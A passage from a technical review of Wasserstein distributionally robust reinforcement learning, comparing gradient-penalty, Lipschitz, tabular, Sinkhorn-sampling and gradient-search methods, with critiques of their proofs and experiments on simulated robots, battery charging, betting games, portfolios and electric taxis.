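where εm is the distance that the first-order plan moves each grain. The conditions are restrictive, however. No single point may carry positive probability, which rules out a nominal distribution made of data points, and the slope must stay away from 0, which rules out plateaus. The condition on curvature holds when v is strongly convex, but in that case the first-order estimate was already safe.

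Bartl and colleagues show that the worst-case expectation at a positive radius falls at a rate given by the same kind of formula, but with the gradients taken at the worst-case distribution instead of the nominal one. An algorithm could therefore also move the states in several small steps, recomputing the gradients between them, though this requires a backward pass for every step.

If the exact worst case at some positive W1 radius is known, the bound that Wang and Blanchet use for enlarged balls limits how much lower the worst case can be at a larger radius, without using a gradient. For a non-negative v, increasing the radius by 10 per cent lowers the worst case by at most 10 per cent of the nominal expectation. The bound does not limit how far the worst case falls in the first step away from ε = 0.

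A network with ReLU activations also has kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. Bartl and colleagues extend their theorem to some functions with kinks, provided the nominal distribution has a density, so that the next state falls exactly on a kink with probability 0. In practice, a next state near a kink is a greater problem, because the estimate is then reliable only for moves too short to reach the kink, as with the robot at 6.1 metres.

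### State-conservative policy optimization

*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (Hou, Pang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the search over next-state distributions with a search over perturbed states, and tested the resulting algorithm on balancing a pole on a cart. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (Kuang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) added the gradient approximation, which makes the search fast enough for harder control tasks.

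Kuang and colleagues start from the exact dual, in which one multiplier λ applies to all possible next states, so the adversary can use the whole budget on a few of them. They replace the expectation with the single next state that the agent observed, and choose λ separately for each observed state. If the value function is convex, the result is the lowest value within a distance ε of that state.

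Each next state now has its own budget, so this is the worst case over a W∞ ball, which is milder than the worst case over a W1 ball. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ when transitions are random. The two are equal if all transitions are deterministic, including those the adversary may choose.

Finding the lowest value in the ball would still require an inner optimization for every training example. Kuang and colleagues approximate the value function by its tangent instead. They measure distance by the largest coordinate change, so the adversary can shift every coordinate by ε at once, and the minimum is

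V(s′) − ε‖∇V(s′)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes.

They add this penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for acting randomly. The critic minimizes ½(Q(s, a) − y)², with the target

y = r + γ [ Q⁻(s′, a′) − ε‖∇Q⁻(s′, a′)‖₁ − α log π(a′|s′) ],

where π(a′|s′) is the policy's probability density for action a′, α weights the reward for randomness, and Q⁻ is the smaller output of two target networks. The gradient includes the effect of s′ on the choice of a′. The actor maximizes the matching expression for the current state,

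Q(s, a) − ε‖∇Q(s, a)‖₁ − α log π(a|s).

(Kuang and colleagues print both expressions without the norm signs, which would subtract a vector from a number. Their derivation makes the intended meaning clear.)

They prove that the update with the exact minimum is a contraction, so repeating it converges to a single solution. The proof doesn't apply to the gradient version, because two value functions can be almost equal everywhere and still have very different slopes. A ripple 0.01 deep with sides of slope 2 changes the value by at most 0.01, but at ε = 0.4 it can change the penalty by 0.8. This may be one reason the method works only for small ε.

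#### Results on simulated robots

Kuang and colleagues trained agents to control four systems in the MuJoCo physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running "half-cheetah" and a double pendulum. They ran the training five times for each method on each task, then changed the mass or the friction and tested the agents without further training.

The penalized agent was more robust than plain SAC and performed almost identically to it in the original environment. It also had higher average returns in most tasks than an action-robust agent, which trains against an adversary that sometimes replaces the agent's action. The action-robust agent lost performance in several of the original environments.

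Domain randomization varies chosen physical parameters during training, so its users must know in advance what may change. Agents trained with varying mass coped well with new masses but poorly with new friction, and agents trained with varying friction showed the reverse. The gradient penalty helped with both, although its training varied neither. Kuang and colleagues also applied the penalty to the critic alone and to the actor alone, and found that both contributed. The penalty made training about 32 per cent slower.

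They chose ε = 0.005 by a search on the hopper and used it for all tasks. The agents' inputs were normalized, so this radius is half a per cent of each coordinate's standard deviation. Performance was similar for ε between 0.001 and 0.005, but the policies were worse at 0.01. As a first guess, they recommend an ε that makes the penalty about 0.5 per cent of the original objective. This rule is for tuning a regularizer and is not based on how far the real transition law may lie from the simulator.

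### Explicit Lipschitz Value Estimation

Chen, Liu and Katz (2024), in *Explicit Lipschitz Value Estimation Enhances Policy Robustness Against Perturbation*, suspected that the method was sensitive to ε because a critic's gradients are large and inaccurate early in training. They made two changes. The first replaces the tangent with a second evaluation of the critic. From the sign of each slope, they compute the state to which the tangent approximation would send the adversary,

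ŝ = s − ε sign(∇Q(s, a)),

and use the critic's actual output there. This is the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to construct adversarial inputs for image classifiers.

The ramp shows what this change does and doesn't fix. Put the fine ripple on it and start at 5 metres, where the value is about 0.5. Depending on which side of a ripple the state lies, the measured slope is 2.5 or −1.5, while the slope of the ramp is 0.5. With ε = 0.4, the estimates of the worst value within reach are:

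| Measured slope | Tangent | Critic evaluated at ŝ | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −1.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The last two columns are accurate to about 0.01. The tangent is far too pessimistic in both cases. The second evaluation corrects this when the slope has the right sign. When the sign is wrong, the state moves uphill and the estimated "worst case" is above the nominal value. Since ŝ is one of the states within the adversary's reach, its value cannot be below the exact minimum, so any error makes the estimate too high, which is unsafe.

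The second change is a penalty that makes the critic itself flatter. The full critic loss is

(Q(s, a) − y)² + λ (Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a))²,

and the target y uses the value at ŝ′, the perturbed next state:

y = r + γ [ Q⁻(ŝ′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ].

Here λ is the weight of the penalty, not the multiplier in the dual. The λ term directly trains the critic to be less steep, whereas Kuang and colleagues subtract a slope from the target, which lowers the value of actions that lead to states where the critic is steep. For small ε the λ term is about λε²‖∇Q‖₁², so doubling ε also quadruples the flattening effect.

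The threat also differs subtly from the one in Kuang and colleagues' method, where the agent can respond to the disturbance. In the target here, the agent chooses a′ for the undisturbed state s′, but the critic evaluates that action at the disturbed state ŝ′. The agent can't respond to the disturbance, as if its sensors had missed it.

Chen and colleagues justify a flatter critic by proving the classical bound L_r/(1 − γL_P) for robust values, assuming deterministic transitions. Their proof requires every transition function in the uncertainty set to be Lipschitz. But the set, as they define it, includes functions that jump by up to 2ε, so this condition can't hold. The result is easy to repair if the adversary can shift the next state by up to ε in any direction, because taking the minimum over such shifts never increases a Lipschitz constant. Then only the nominal transitions need a finite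 constant. At their discount factor of 0.99, however, that constant has to be below about 1.01, and they acknowledge that velocities jump when a robot's foot hits the floor. They argue that the condition can still hold locally, between contacts.

#### Scores in 121 perturbed environments

Chen and colleagues trained agents with plain SAC, Kuang and colleagues' method, and their own method, with four runs each. They tested every agent on all combinations of 11 mass settings and 11 friction settings. For each distance from zero to five steps, they found the lowest mean reward among settings within that distance of the original. The robustness score is the average of these six minimums. Each cell below lists results for plain SAC, the gradient penalty and explicit Lipschitz estimation, in that order.

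| Task | Original environment | Average of all 121 | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,445 / 5,245 / 5,439 | 4,739 / 4,626 / 4,751 | 3,308 / 3,485 / 3,602 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,961 / 9,462 / 9,019 | 7,062 / 7,297 / 6,907 | 6,619 / 6,809 / 6,041 |
| Walker | 4,321 / 4,844 / 4,825 | 3,426 / 3,723 / 4,198 | 2,924 / 2,781 / 3,649 |
| Hopper | 2,905 / 2,795 / 3,324 | 1,522 / 1,617 / 2,132 | 1,266 / 1,426 / 1,943 |

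Neither method performed much worse than plain SAC in the original environment. The largest drop was about 4 per cent, for the gradient penalty on both the ant and the hopper.

The gradient penalty looks less effective here than in the original experiments. On the walker, it raised the average score by 9 per cent and the score in the original environment by 12 per cent, so the agent became better overall but not more robust. Its robustness score on that task was slightly lower than plain SAC's.

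Explicit Lipschitz estimation did best on the hopper and the walker. Averaged over all the environments, it kept 64 per cent of its original score on the hopper, compared with 52 per cent for plain SAC, and 87 per cent on the walker, compared with 79 per cent. It made almost no difference to the ant's average score, and on the half-cheetah its robustness score was the lowest of the three, 9 per cent below plain SAC.

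With four runs per method, most of the improvements were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The gains over plain SAC on the hopper were the clearest, and were significant at 1 per cent. No gain over the gradient penalty was significant at 5 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they need more runs.

Their tests on the hopper support the idea that the flattening term matters. The second evaluation alone sometimes failed to beat the gradient penalty, but performance stayed more stable as ε increased to 0.01 when the flattening term was included. Because a larger ε also strengthens the flattening, these tests don't show how much of that stability comes from better estimates of the worst case.

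Neither paper reports how far a change in mass or friction moves the next state, so it is unclear whether the test environments lie within the radius used in training. Some probably lie outside it, because if a heavier robot's foot reaches the floor one time step earlier, its velocity at that step can differ by far more than half a per cent of a standard deviation.

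## Computing the worst case without a Lipschitz constant: four systems

The exact dual doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, but it requires minimizing v(y) + λ d(z, y) over all states y for each nominal next state z. When v comes from a neural network, there is no formula for this inner minimum, and the agent must compute it for every transition in every training batch.

Four systems handle the inner minimum in different ways. One applies the dual to a quantity that has a formula, another lists all the states, a third draws states at random, and the fourth searches by gradient descent.

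### A safety margin for battery charging

Kandel and Moura put the Wasserstein ball around the errors of a learned constraint rather than around a transition law. Their agent charges a simulated lithium-ion battery as fast as it can while keeping the voltage at or below 3.6 volts. Besides a Q-network, it has a second network, D, which estimates the total future violation if the agent takes an action now and then behaves as safely as possible. Among the actions with D ≤ 0, the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value.

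Early in training, D is unreliable, so the agent adds a margin q and counts any voltage above 3.6 − q as a violation. This lets it learn about the limit before reaching it. The margin depends on D's temporal-difference errors, the gaps between the network's outputs and its training targets. After each update, the agent collects these errors and constructs a W1 ball around their distribution. It then looks for the smallest interval that an error falls outside with probability at most η under every distribution in the ball.

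The Lipschitz bound is no help here, because the probability of falling outside an interval is the expectation of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the interval's ends. The dual works anyway. For an interval from −σ to σ and recorded errors R₁, R₂ and so on, the worst-case probability of falling outside is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + average of max(0, 1 − λ max(0, σ − |R_j|)) }.

The adversary must move the error R_j by σ − |R_j| to push it out of the interval. Its best choice therefore has a formula, so only σ and λ remain unknown, and finding them takes little time.

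Suppose every recorded error is 0. The adversary can move a share ε/σ of the probability to distance σ, so keeping that share below η = 0.02 requires a margin σ of 50 times the radius ε. Kandel and Moura use the same radius formula as the path planner, with a range of 0.2 volts and 98 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.56/√N volts for N errors. The agent would need about 20,000 errors to bring the margin below the full range.

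According to Kandel and Moura, the margin shrinks to 0 as the errors do. This can happen because they divide the errors by their standard deviation before the calculation and scale the result back afterwards. But the radius, measured in volts, then shrinks with the errors, which the formula justifies only if the range of possible errors has shrunk too. The formula also assumes independent samples, whereas these errors all come from one network fitted to the same data. Kandel and Moura themselves caution that temporal-difference errors are not exactly modelling errors, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't strictly carry over.

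The margin seems to have been large enough. Over ten runs, 3 of 240 exploratory episodes exceeded the voltage limit, not counting the first episode of each run, when the margin is not yet active. The comparison agent used plain deep Q-learning with a penalty of 1 for each step above the limit. It exceeded the limit regularly, and six of its ten runs ended with a policy that didn't charge the battery at all.

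A harder study used a detailed electrochemical model with several constraints and an allowed violation rate of 5 per cent. The robust agent violated at least one constraint in 4.82 per cent of time steps. It broke the temperature limit more often than the plain agent because it charged more aggressively. The robust agent took 362 seconds per episode, compared with 90 for the plain agent, though some of that time must have gone into training the constraint networks.

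Neither study includes an agent with constraint networks and a margin of zero, so the benefit of the Wasserstein calculation itself is unknown. The margin is the same in every state, as is the path planner's penalty, but only the margin can change the agent's choices directly, because it moves the boundary between allowed and excluded actions.

### Listing every state

On a finite state space, finding the inner minimum only takes a pass through the list of states. Neufeld and Sester (2022), in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, built a tabular algorithm on this. For action a in state s, let

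f(y) = r(s, a, y) + γ max Q(y, b)

be the value of landing in y, where the maximum runs over the next action b. The agent first finds the λ that maximizes the dual for the nominal distribution of (s, a). It then observes a next state s′ and updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ min over y of ( f(y) + λ d(s′, y) ) − λε − Q(s, a) ].

The order of these steps matters. Take the ramp between two plateaus again, with half the nominal mass at 5 metres, half at 9 metres and ε = 0.4. The best λ for the whole distribution is 0.5. The table compares the resulting targets with those of an agent that picks a new λ after each observation:

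| Observed next state | Target with λ = 0.5 | Target with the best λ for that state alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 m | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The exact worst case is 0.55. Choosing λ after the observation gives each nominal point its own budget of 0.4, so the adversary can't use less at 9 metres and more at 5 metres, where it lowers the value more. The average target is then too high. To avoid this error, the agent must know the nominal distribution, which ordinary Q-learning doesn't require.

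Neufeld and Sester prove that the table converges to the robust Q-function with probability 1 if the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair and the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... do. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions but no Lipschitz condition, and it also covers higher-order Wasserstein balls.

A second version of the theorem covers states that consist of the last few observations. Only the newest observation is uncertain, so the algorithm prevents the adversary from changing the older ones by assigning an infinite distance to any such change. By contrast, the path planner's Lipschitz constant also covered inputs that the noise couldn't change.

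With n states, each λ the agent tries can take up to n² evaluations. For 11 states, that is 121. A robot with eight inputs and ten levels for each has 100 million states, so each λ can take up to 10¹⁶ evaluations.

#### The exact worst case in a betting game

Neufeld and Sester test the algorithm on a version of the earlier coin-toss betting game in which a tie loses the bet. The payoff therefore jumps by 2 dollars between neighbouring numbers of heads, so L = 2, and at ε = 0.5 the Lipschitz penalty is a full dollar. For a bet on more heads, counting only the next toss, the expected winnings are:

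| Heads now | Fair coins | Lipschitz bound, ε = 0.5 | Exact worst case, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | −0.002 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.89 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.66 | −0.34 | −0.05 |

An agent that relied on the Lipschitz bound would never bet, since no bet can win more than a dollar. The exact worst case favours betting on more heads after 0, 1 or 2 heads and, by symmetry, on fewer after 8, 9 or 10. The trained agent learned exactly this policy. The bound is loose because it treats every outcome as if it lay next to the boundary between winning and losing. After a toss with no heads, the most likely next result is five heads, which the adversary would have to move by five to turn the win into a loss.

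The exact calculation is still cautious. Neufeld and Sester trained agents with several radii and let each play 100,000 rounds with coins that land heads with probability p. These are the total profits in dollars:

| p | Ordinary Q-learning | Robust, ε = 0.5 | Robust, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35,082 | 9,920 | 2,050 |
| 0.4 | 22,892 | 13,323 | 4,387 |
| 0.3 | −1,567 | 16,491 | 11,091 |
| 0.2 | −18,438 | 4,554 | 15,201 |
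| 0.1 | −31,386 | −24,728 | −8,174 |

The W1 distance between ten fair coins and ten coins with probability p is 10 × |p − 0.5|, so the ball with ε = 1 covers p from 0.4 to 0.6. At p = 0.4, on the edge of that ball, the ordinary agent earned five times as much as the robust one. The robust agent overtook it only at p = 0.3, outside the ball it had trained for. An agent trained with ε = 2 never bet.

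This happens because the Wasserstein ball includes distributions that the coins can't produce. In the worst distribution for a bet, results that would barely have won become ties, and no change in the coins' bias can have that effect. Computing the exact worst case removes the slack in the Lipschitz bound, but the agent is still more cautious than it needs to be because it guards against distributions that can't occur.

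In a second example, the agent predicts which of four bands Apple's next daily stock return will fall into. The robust agent was right 28.7 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 23.4 per cent, while random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The two agents' scores match 27 and 22 correct predictions out of 94, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Drawing states at random

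A continuous state space has no list to go through. Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning*, replace the minimum with a smooth approximation that a computer can estimate from random states. They define the ball with the Sinkhorn distance, which adds a second term to the average distance moved:

average distance + δ × relative entropy.

The relative entropy measures how far the transport plan is from one that ignores where each grain started and sends it to a random destination drawn from a fixed prior distribution ν. In the dual, the minimum over y turns into a soft minimum,

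−λδ log E_ν[ exp( −( f(y) + λ d(s′, y) ) / (λδ) ) ],

where y is drawn from ν. The exponential gives most of the weight to the states where f(y) + λ d(s′, y) is lowest. As δ shrinks to 0, the soft minimum approaches the lowest value over all the states that ν can produce.

To build a training target, the agent takes a stored transition (s, a, s′) and draws several states y from ν. It evaluates the reward and the target network at each y and computes the soft minimum. It then uses gradient ascent on λ to maximize the soft minimum minus λε, with a separate λ for each transition, and takes the highest value found as the target. The λ search takes most of the extra time, so the agent stores each λ as the starting point for the next visit to the same transition. The agent also has to know the reward function, because it needs rewards for states it has never reached.

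#### What the smoothing changes

Relative entropy is never negative, so the Sinkhorn distance between two distributions is at least their Wasserstein distance. A Sinkhorn ball therefore lies inside the Wasserstein ball of the same radius, and an adversary confined to it is weaker. With all the mass at 9 metres on the ramp, ε = 0.4 and a uniform prior over the 10-metre track, the worst case is 0.93 for δ = 0.01 metres and 1.00 for δ = 0.1, compared with the exact Wasserstein value of 0.92.

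For δ much above 0.1, the ball in this example is empty, because every smoothed plan has a transport cost above 0.4. The dual then has no maximum, since raising λ raises the target without limit, and a calculation meant to find the worst case returns an arbitrarily high value. Lu and colleagues' program warns when this happens, and they adjusted their settings until it no longer occurred.

Too few random states can cause the same failure. When δ is small, at least one of them has to lie within about ε of s′. This is easy in one dimension, but in an eight-dimensional unit cube, a ball of radius 0.1 fills about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of the volume, so it would take about 25 million draws from a uniform prior to put one state inside it on average.

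The choice of prior matters too. Lu and colleagues tested a prior that rarely produces large values on a problem whose worst case lies at large values, and the calculated worst case stayed wrong however small they made δ.

Choosing a separate λ for each transition also causes error, because maximizing over λ after seeing the next state makes the average target too high. In the table for the ramp, it was 0.61 instead of 0.55. Lu and colleagues call the single observed next state an unbiased sample, which is true for a fixed λ. The error disappears if transitions are deterministic under the nominal law, and it grows when the best λ differs greatly between next states.

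#### A gambling game and a stock portfolio

Lu and colleagues first tested the method on a game whose state is a number between 0 and 1. The agent bets that the next number will be higher or lower, or doesn't bet, and wins or loses the difference, with losses multiplied by 5. It has to estimate the distribution from only five samples. They repeated the game 100 times, with new samples and a newly trained agent each time:

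| Agent | Mean reward per step | 5% quantile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 0.032 | −0.110 | 0.062 |
| Robust, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.0001 | 0.031 | −0.076 | 0.051 |
| Robust, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.0001 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| Robust, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 | 0.041 | −0.034 | 0.055 |
| Robust, ε = 0.2, δ = 0.0001 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.025 |

With ε = 0.1, the bad outcomes nearly disappeared and the mean rose by almost half, although the median fell. When losses counted no more than gains, the robust agent did no better than the ordinary one.

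Raising δ to 0.01 made the bad outcomes worse. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a prior that doesn't match the true distribution, but the smaller ball probably also contributes. With a uniform prior on this interval, the entropy term uses about 0.04 of the radius, which leaves 0.06 for moving probability. Consistent with this, the mean and the 5 per cent quantile fall between those for ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

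In the portfolio task, the agent decides each day how much of its money to hold in the S&P 500, from −100 to 100 per cent. A generative model trained on the index simulates the returns. The state has 63 numbers, 60 of them past returns, but the ball covers only the next return, so the random states are one-dimensional. These are averages over simulated paths as long as the period from 1995 to 2023:

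| Strategy | Final wealth | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the index | 22 | 0.140 | 0.73 |
| Deep Q-learning | 1,033 | 0.104 | 2.17 |
| Robust, ε = 0.0025 | 60 | 0.082 | 1.81 |
| Robust, ε = 0.0035 | 46 | 0.072 | 1.80 |

The Sharpe ratio here is the mean return divided by its volatility. The simulator follows the nominal law, so the ordinary agent should do better. The table shows what the robust agent gives up when the nominal law is right. The robust agent ends with about a seventeenth of the ordinary agent's wealth. Its Sharpe ratio is also lower, though it still beats holding the index.

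The radius ε = 0.0025 lets the adversary lower the mean return by up to 0.25 per cent a day, about six times the simulated index's average daily gain of about 0.04 per cent. An agent that guards against this worst case has little reason to hold the index for its average growth alone.

Lu and colleagues also tested the agents on the actual S&P 500, and present the case study as evidence that the robust agent can achieve better risk-adjusted returns than the ordinary one. The simulator was trained on data from the same index, so if its training period overlaps the test period, the shift from simulator to index is milder than the one an investor would face in a new market.

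### Searching by gradient descent

Nguyen and colleagues, whose proof of the Lipschitz bound appeared earlier, don't use that bound to train their electric taxis. Their system controls 1,000 simulated vehicles in New York. The uncertain quantity is a scenario ξ, which lists the ride demand and travel times between city zones. That is far too many numbers for a list of states or for random draws. The training target is

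y = r − λε + min over ξ of [ γ^Δ V(s′(ξ)) + λ d(ξ, ξ̂) ],

where ξ̂ is the observed scenario, s′(ξ) is the state it leads to, and Δ is how many time steps the action takes. To find the minimum, the algorithm starts at ξ̂ and takes a fixed number of gradient steps through the value network, staying within a bounded region around ξ̂.

The algorithm adjusts λ after each search instead of maximizing over it. It compares the distance the scenario has moved with a target distance, then raises λ if the scenario moved too far, which increases the penalty on movement, and lowers λ if it moved too little. Because all transitions share one slowly changing λ, the algorithm avoids the error of fitting a separate multiplier to each sample.

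If the search finds the exact inner minimum, this rule gives a cautious lower bound. At the best λ for a ball of radius ε, the average distance moved equals ε. Nguyen and colleagues set ε to 0.3 but the target distance to 0.2, so λ should settle above its best value. The bound is still valid, as it would be at any λ, but it is lower than necessary.

An incomplete search can instead put the supposed lower bound above the true worst case. At 9 metres on the ramp, the value function is flat, so a gradient search that starts there can stay there and miss the drop five metres away. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, it would give 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, whereas the correct dual value at this λ is 0.46 and the exact worst case is 0.92. Because the state hasn't moved, the update rule then keeps lowering λ until it reaches 0, which raises the target to the nominal value of 1.00.

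In the taxi experiment, λ fell smoothly during training while the distance moved increased at first and then levelled off. The search was therefore making progress, but nobody knows how close it came to the true minimum.

#### A maximum where the proof needs a minimum

Nguyen and colleagues prove that their robust Bellman operator is a contraction, but the operator in the theorem takes the supremum over ξ of γ^Δ V(s′(ξ)) − λ d(ξ, ξ̂). As written, the theorem therefore covers an optimistic agent, which assumes the best scenario for the taxi company after a penalty for distance from ξ̂. The training target uses the worst scenario instead.

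The repair needs only the fact that if two functions differ by at most D everywhere, their minima differ by at most D, just as their maxima do. The operator with the minimum is therefore also a contraction for a fixed λ. The theorem still doesn't cover the algorithm in use, which changes λ as it runs and finds the minimum only approximately.

#### How much the Wasserstein part contributes

The complete system earned a net profit of $1.22 million over a week of held-out taxi data, and plain soft actor-critic earned $0.63 million. But the plain agent also lacked the system's feasibility projection, an optimizer that turns the network's proposals into assignments that respect battery, charger and grid limits. Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts one at a time:

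| Version | Net profit | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | $1.22 million | 167 hours |
| Without the Wasserstein part | $1.18 million | 138 hours |
| Wasserstein part with plain distance | $1.14 million | 143 hours |
| Without the feasibility projection | $0.66 million | 24 hours |

The Wasserstein part accounts for $0.04 million of the $0.59 million gap. It raised profit by about 3 per cent and training time by 21 per cent. The difference was similar without the projection, where the robust version earned $0.66 million and plain soft actor-critic $0.63 million. Nguyen and colleagues give one profit figure for each version and no spread between training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

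If the figures are reliable, the choice of distance matters as much as robustness. The complete system uses a distance that accounts for which zones are neighbours, so it treats a local shift in demand as more plausible than a scattered one. With plain Euclidean distance, the robust system earned less than the version with no Wasserstein part.

### Cost and direction of error

None of these experiments includes an agent with a certified Lipschitz penalty, so the comparison has to rest on how the methods work:

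| Method | Extra work | Can the average target exceed the exact worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| Certified Lipschitz penalty | One certificate per action at each refresh of the target network | No |
| Neufeld and Sester | Up to n² evaluations for each λ, with n states | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Random states and a λ search for every transition | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Several gradient steps for every transition | Yes |

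(The answers take the current value function as given. They don't include its own error, which can make any of these targets too high.)

The last column matters most for a safety guarantee. Any state y that a search finds gives a value at or above the true minimum, so stopping early can only raise the dual expression for a given λ. A poor choice of λ lowers it. These errors may cancel, but the agent can't determine whether they have. A certified Lipschitz penalty can only make the estimate too low, which keeps the guarantee valid, but the bound can be as uninformative as it was in the coin game.

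A certified Lipschitz constant L for v can also bound the error of a grid search. Suppose the agent evaluates v(y) + λ d(z, y) on a grid, and every state is within h of a grid point. Compared with their values at the nearest grid point, v can be lower by at most Lh and the distance term by at most λh. The true minimum is therefore at least the grid minimum minus (L + λ)h.

On the 10-metre track, 501 points spaced 2 centimetres apart give h = 0.01. With the mass at 9 metres and λ = 0.2, the corrected bound is 0.913, compared with an exact worst case of 0.92 and a Lipschitz bound of 0.80. If the certified constant is 5, ten times the true one, the corrected bound is still 0.868, while the ordinary Lipschitz bound falls to −1. The corrected bound is less sensitive to a poor certificate because the constant multiplies the grid spacing instead of the Wasserstein radius, and the agent can make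 the spacing as small as its computing time allows. This is practical in one or two uncertain dimensions, but in eight, a grid with 500 points per side would have about 4 × 10²¹ points.

The sampling error in the nominal distribution can also be bounded without the Lipschitz constant, provided that v was fixed before sampling. If v lies between 0 and B, so does every inner minimum, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error, as it did for the path planner. For B = 1 and 10,000 independent samples, the error is at most 0.023 for a thousand values of λ at once, with 95 per cent confidence.

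A learning agent, however, fits v to the same samples, so it needs a bound that holds for every function its network could represent. It must also approximate the value function, and the ReLU construction of Huang and colleagues assumes a Lipschitz constant, although their dual doesn't.
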